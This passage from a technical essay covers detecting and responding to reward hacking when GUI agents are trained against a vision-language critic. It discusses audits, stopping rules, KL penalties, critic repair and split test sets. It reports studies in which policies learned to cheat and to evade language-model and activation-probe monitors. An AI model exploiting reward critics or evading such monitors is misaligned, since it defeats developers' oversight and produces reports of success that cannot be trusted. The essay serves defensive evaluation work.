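About 14 of the 20 points come from the critic accepting more failures, and about 6 from the scripts missing more successes. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 62 percent is about 10 points, so the critic probably accounts for between 12 and 17 of the 20 points. With a sample of 25, it could account for between 9 and 19.

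These ranges assume that the sampled runs are independent, which requires drawing them from many tasks. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives and found real bugs in about 48 percent of them. The margin of error would be about 2 points if the programs were independent, but errors cluster by task, so the 95 percent interval runs from 36 to 61 percent.

Zhang's audit also shows how reviewers can blame a program for a fault in the test. An early blind check of 24 programs failed because eight of the verdicts depended on faulty tests. A second check, of 20 programs labelled as wrong, overturned six of the labels. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for recognizing faulty tests and applied them to every program. As the rules improved, the estimated share of truly wrong programs fell from 69 to 60 and then to 48 percent. The first estimate had overstated how much bad code the weak tests rewarded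 because it relied too heavily on the stricter tests.

A GUI audit should be blind, meaning the reviewer does not know which evaluator accepted a run or whether it came from early or late in training. Mixing in some runs on which the evaluators agree makes this harder to guess. Wan and colleagues' review of the runs on which Codex and the scripts disagreed was blind, but it covered recorded runs by other agents. They describe no such audit of the training runs behind CUAJudge's 25-point gap.

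Reviewers make mistakes too. When Lù and Kazemnejad had a second expert label one agent's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3 percent of them. If 90 percent of disputed runs are actually failures and reviewers are wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction, they will label about 82 percent as failures. Disputed runs are probably harder to judge than average, so the distortion may be greater. It helps if reviewers can check more than the screenshots. Lù and Kazemnejad's annotators could consult the live environment and the underlying structure of the page. For a desktop task, reviewers would need the saved file or the application's settings.

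### Wrong behaviour that both evaluators accept

An audit of disagreements can't find behaviour that both evaluators wrongly accept, such as sending the requested text message to extra people. If this behaviour becomes more common, C and V can rise together without a gap appearing. The ratio test also misses it, because the ratio stays near 1.

Asking the critic to look for side effects is not yet reliable. Lù and Kazemnejad asked language models to find the runs that their experts had marked for side effects. GPT-4o, given the structure of the final page, caught 92 percent of them, but only 8 percent of its flags were correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer runs, but it caught only 35 percent of the marked ones, and 14 percent of its flags were correct.

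Human reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the runs that both evaluators accepted. If they examine 60 of these runs and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all such runs are bad, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend human validation before deployment because a policy may discover screens that vision-language critics reward even though the task hasn't been done. The reviewers' instructions matter as much as the sample size. If reviewers check only whether the agent sent the requested message, they will also accept runs in which it sent the extra messages.

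## Responses to a gap and what each costs

A held-out rule-based evaluator can reveal that a policy is exploiting the critic, but training keeps rewarding the exploit until a developer intervenes. The developer can stop training, limit how much the policy changes, repair the critic or change the reward. Most of these responses use the evaluator's results to guide training, which makes those results weaker evidence of how well the final policy performs.

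### Stopping and returning to an earlier checkpoint

The simplest response is to go back to a version saved before the exploit spread. The developer should fix the rule for this in advance, because a rising critic score always offers a reason to continue. With 64 validation tasks and four attempts at each, a workable rule is to score the attempts with both evaluators every 15 training steps, and to stop in either of two cases:

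- V is at least 5 points below its earlier best at two checks in a row.
- V fails to beat its earlier best by at least 3 points at two checks in a row, and the unconfirmed gain is above 10 points.

The developer then keeps the last checkpoint that raised V by at least 3 points. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Training step | C | V | Unconfirmed gain | V up by 3 points or more? |
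|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 0 | |
| 15 | 48% | 41% | 2 | Yes |
| 30 | 56% | 46% | 5 | Yes |
| 45 | 65% | 47% | 13 | No |
| 60 | 73% | 45% | 23 | No, so stop |

The developer returns to step 30. V is one point higher at step 45, but that difference is too small to be meaningful, because random variation within runs alone gives the difference between two checkpoints a standard error of about 3.6 points. This noise is also why the rule requires two checks.

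The first case does not require a gap, because a policy can get worse on new tasks while the gap stays small. This happened with OS-Themis in Wan and colleagues' experiments. When the scripts provided the reward, test success rose steadily over the same 75 steps, so training for that long was not harmful in itself.

Each check takes 256 runs. Wan and colleagues used 64 runs per training step, so checking every 15 steps would add about 27 percent to their runs. Stopping training also gives up whatever the policy could still have learned, and it leaves the critic unchanged. If training resumes from step 30 with the same reward, the policy will probably find the same exploit again.

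A developer who changes a setting and resumes training needs several runs to tell whether the change helped. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeatedly trained a computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes, such as failing to click a filter on a job site. In five separate training runs on that mistake, the agent learned to choose the right click on 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of the test screens. They estimate that if other projects' results vary this much, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

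### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty lowers the reward whenever the policy departs from the original model, by β times its KL divergence from that model. Li and colleagues used a penalty only in their larger run, with β set to 0.005.

A rough calculation suggests that a KL penalty this small (β = 0.005) offers little protection. Suppose 1 percent of the original policy's runs are a type of failure that the critic always accepts, and the critic rejects all other runs. If training raises that failure to 99 percent of runs, the average reward increases by 0.98. The KL divergence is then at least 4.5, so the penalty is at least 0.005 × 4.5, or about 0.02. To cancel the gain, β would have to be about 0.22, more than 40 times as large. But a penalty that large would equally discourage a real success that was just as rare at the start. These figures are approximate because GRPO's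 normalization changes how much the penalty weighs against the reward.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a KL penalty in every training run. On the hardest set of programming problems, the policy still learned to cheat in every run that had no other safeguard. Wan and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have reduced CUAJudge's 25-point gap. The penalty is most useful for slowing how fast the policy changes, which gives a developer more checks in which to notice a problem.

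### Repairing the critic

A critic can learn to reject a new exploit if its training data contains examples of it. In WebRL, a system for training web agents, the reward model trains on the current policy's runs. Hu and colleagues explain that this reduces the mismatch between the behaviour the reward model was trained on and the behaviour it judges. They add that keeping a judge reliable while a policy optimizes against it for a long time is still an open problem.

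The new runs also need labels, and script verdicts are a poor source of them. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and script labels for runs on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark. The scripts passed 22.4 percent of the runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, while the paper's published figures imply that people judged about 30 percent successful. A critic retrained to match the scripts would learn to reject some of the good runs.

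Human labels avoid this but take time. If reviewers label only runs that the critic accepts and the scripts reject, the critic learns only about failures that scripts can catch. Adding a random sample of other runs reduces this problem.

Any repair to the critic also makes earlier values of C incomparable with later ones, because the old and new critics score runs differently. The developer has to rescore saved runs from earlier checkpoints with the new critic before calculating the unconfirmed gain.

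A prompt-based critic like OS-Themis can be improved without retraining by using a stronger model. Li and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model with the 235-billion-parameter one in one role at a time. The change mattered most for the Judge and the Verifier, while a larger Reviewer mainly raised precision.

*Gaia2* made a narrower repair by adding the style check that stopped its policy from fooling the verifier. The exploit appeared on search tasks, where sending the answer is the only action a successful run needs that changes anything, so the verifier had little else to check.

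They also test the verifier directly. They take a correct sequence of actions, change it in a way known to preserve or destroy its correctness, and check whether the verdict is right. A GUI developer could do the same by removing the save step from a successful run, and could add every exploit found in training to the tests. These tests are easy to repeat after each repair, but they cover only exploits that someone has already thought of or seen.

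### Letting the critic inspect the live environment

Some critics look for evidence that never appeared on the screen during the run. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a reasoning model write a short checking task, which a second GUI agent carries out after the policy has finished. If the original task was to take two photos, the second agent opens the gallery and looks for them. The reasoning model then compares what the second agent found with what the original run appeared to show.

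Checking whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7 percent of the checking tasks, averaging 6.2 steps, and 53.6 percent of the ordinary tasks, averaging 14.7 steps. In one comparison, the full method reduced wrong acceptances from 7.7 to 2.6 percent of all runs and wrong rejections from 3.4 to 2.6 percent. These percentages fit a sample of 116 runs; if that was the sample size, wrong acceptances fell from about nine to three. At roughly $0.06 per run, judging the 4,800 runs in one training experiment by Wan and colleagues would cost about $290.

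Dai and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work, but Cui and colleagues tried it with both ProRe and their own critic, VAGEN. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots, and as a last resort it runs commands or operates the software itself. On the UI-TARS runs with human labels, VAGEN had 88.5 percent precision and 90.1 percent recall, compared with 76.6 and 79.4 percent for ZeroGUI on the same underlying model.

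They then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 synthetic tasks. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4 to 34.3 percent with VAGEN's reward and to 30.5 percent with ProRe's. The difference between the two critics is about 14 of the 361 tasks. These are final scores from the scripts, so they show that the policy improved, but not how far C and V moved apart during training.

VAGEN took an average of 15.3 steps to verify a UI-TARS run. At that rate, verifying 16 attempts at each of 6,000 tasks would take about 1.5 million steps. Restoring the environment to its state at the end of a run so that the critic can check it again is also slow and takes a lot of storage. Cui and colleagues avoid this by limiting repeated checks to actions that read the environment without changing it.

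Live inspection can also interfere with the held-out check. A critic that clicks around in an app may change the data that the script reads, and AndroidWorld's cleanup code deletes evidence that the critic needs. The safe order is to run the script's check, then the critic, then the cleanup.

Even when the order is right, a critic that searches the same database as the script may make the same mistakes, such as overlooking extra copies of a text message. Live inspection can therefore improve the critic's accuracy but make its agreement with the scripts less informative.

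### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan corrected the reward without changing the critic. They replaced each verdict *r* with (*r* − α) / (ρ − α), where ρ is the critic's recall and α is its false-positive rate. The correction relies on these rates staying stable. With a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, an accepted run receives 1.29 and a rejected run −0.14, so the reward averages 1 for real successes and 0 for failures.

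Suppose the policy now finds a kind of failure that the critic always accepts. Each such run receives a reward of 1.29, more than the average real success receives. If these runs raise the overall false-positive rate to 40 percent, failures receive 0.43 on average instead of 0.

Measuring α again does not solve the problem. With α set to 40 percent, an accepted run receives (1 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4), or 1.5, and a rejected run receives −1. The averages are correct again, but the exploit now receives 1.5 while a real success still receives 1 on average. The formula uses one error rate for all failures, so it does not separate the kind the policy has learned to produce from the rest.

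The correction therefore suits a critic whose errors are stable and scattered. Keeping the estimates current requires labelling new runs throughout training, and if the labels come from the held-out scripts, those scripts begin to influence the reward.

### Adding the scripts' verdict to the reward

On tasks that have a script, a developer can add the critic's score to the script's result, as StainFlow and ADMIRE do on AndroidWorld. The script checks the final state, and the critic can distinguish between attempts that the script scores equally.

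How the developer combines the two scores greatly affects how much training reinforces the critic's mistakes. Suppose that in a group of four runs, run A succeeds, the critic wrongly accepts run B, and both evaluators reject the other two. With the critic alone, A and B each have an advantage of +1.00. If the reward is the average of the two verdicts, A's advantage is +1.51 and B's is +0.30, so training still reinforces the failed run, but much less.

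This protection disappears on tasks that the policy can't yet do. If A also fails and both evaluators reject it, the average rewards are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so B receives +1.73, the same as with the critic alone. Rewarding only runs that both evaluators accept would prevent this, because all four runs would receive 0. But the policy would then get no reward for good runs that the scripts reject, which made up 44 percent of successes on Lù and Kazemnejad's web tasks.

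Either way, the scripts are no longer an independent check on those tasks. The critic is still the only judge of tasks without a script, so exploits can remain there.

### Penalizing or dropping suspicious runs

A developer can also use disagreement between the evaluators to flag runs, then penalize or discard them. Wong and colleagues studied this kind of intervention in text tasks with known loopholes, where a four-billion-parameter policy learned to cheat without being prompted to. Some of their detectors were language models that read the policy's answers, and others were *probes*, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations.

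Simply penalizing flagged answers failed in most runs on the programming tasks, because the policy learned to cheat in ways that the detector missed. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Artificial detectors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate. The policy could learn the real detectors' mistakes because, unlike the random errors, they followed a pattern.

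A second language model was also a weak safeguard. In three of the runs, the detector model's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and three other models not used in training lost 30 to 34 percent on the same answers. This is direct evidence against using another vision-language model as the only held-out evaluator, although the tasks were text-based and all the judges may have been too weak.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but caused other damage. Under the heaviest of the penalties that scaled with the detector's score, 40 percent of runs ended with a policy whose answers were almost all wrong. Dropping flagged answers did less damage. It stopped the policy from changing its internal activations to evade the probes, but not from cheating in ways the probes had always missed, and it brought no benefit with language-model detectors.

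Using easier problems also reduced cheating. Without any detector, the policy learned to cheat in 60 percent of runs on the easiest set and in all runs on the hardest. Real success gives a policy another way to earn reward, so a GUI developer might start with tasks that the agent can sometimes complete. Combining easier problems, a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging worked much better than the simple penalty in two other settings. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed cheating without reducing performance.

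When GUI scripts are the detector, dropping runs can also remove more good runs than bad ones. Suppose a critic with SeekJudge-9B's error rates judged 1,000 of Lù and Kazemnejad's web runs, and its errors were independent of the scripts' errors. It would accept about 164 runs that the scripts reject. Dropping all of them would remove about 94 real successes and 70 failures.

### Why steering weakens the check

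The scripts' verdicts become less useful for evaluating the policy the more they are used to train or select it. Using them to choose one of five checkpoints passes on at most 2.3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Including the verdict on every run in the reward could pass on up to 4,800 bits in one of Wan and colleagues' trainings, giving the policy far more opportunity to learn the scripts' peculiarities.

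| Use of the scripts' verdicts | What a later rise in V on the same tasks can show |
|---|---|
| Reading them once, after training | Progress, with ordinary sampling error |
| Stopping training or choosing a checkpoint | Progress, overstated by the selection |
| Retraining or recalibrating the critic | Progress, but the critic may now share the scripts' mistakes |
| Rewarding, penalizing or dropping runs | Better performance on these scripts, which may come from exploiting them |

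Sahu and Pandey's work shows the value of an evaluator that is independent of the verifier used in training. Their verifier, a Claude model, chose the screens for testing, supplied the correct actions for training, and defined the right action when results were scored. A high score could therefore show only that the agent had learned to match the verifier's judgment. For their claim about completed tasks, they used a separate program that reads the database of the test site, a copy of LinkedIn. It passed the trained agent on 8 of 20 attempts to send a connection request with a note, and the original agent on 0 of 15.

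### Separate scripts for steering and for the final report

A developer can use scripted tasks both to guide training and to check the finished policy independently by splitting them into two sets before training. The *steering set* is used for anything that affects the policy, including stopping, choosing checkpoints, estimating error rates and finding runs to audit. The *final set* stays unused until the policy is finished, and nobody should use its tasks or verdicts to design the critic.

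Tasks that share an evaluation function should be in the same set when tasks are divided into a steering set and a final set. Many tasks share checking code, so a random split of OSWorld, for example, would put some functions in both sets. A policy that had learned to satisfy a faulty function during steering would then pass the final tasks that use it. It also helps if the final set contains apps that the steering set does not.

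Before opening the final set of tasks, the developer writes down which policies to compare and how many attempts each will make. The original and trained policies then attempt the same tasks, and both evaluators score every attempt. If the claim is about a training method rather than one agent, the comparison should include policies from several separate training runs, all tested when the set is opened. People should also review a sample of the attempts, including some that both evaluators accepted.

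Keeping a separate final set requires either accepting less precise pass rates or writing more tasks. With four runs per task, splitting 128 scripted tasks in half raises the standard error of a pass rate from about 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Using all 128 to guide development and writing 64 more for the final set would take about 130 hours at the pace of OSWorld's developers.

The final set can also be used only once. If a disappointing result leads the developer to change the critic or the training, those tasks become part of the steering set, and the next report needs new ones. Putting new names and dates into an old AndroidWorld template would not be enough, because the same code would still check the result.
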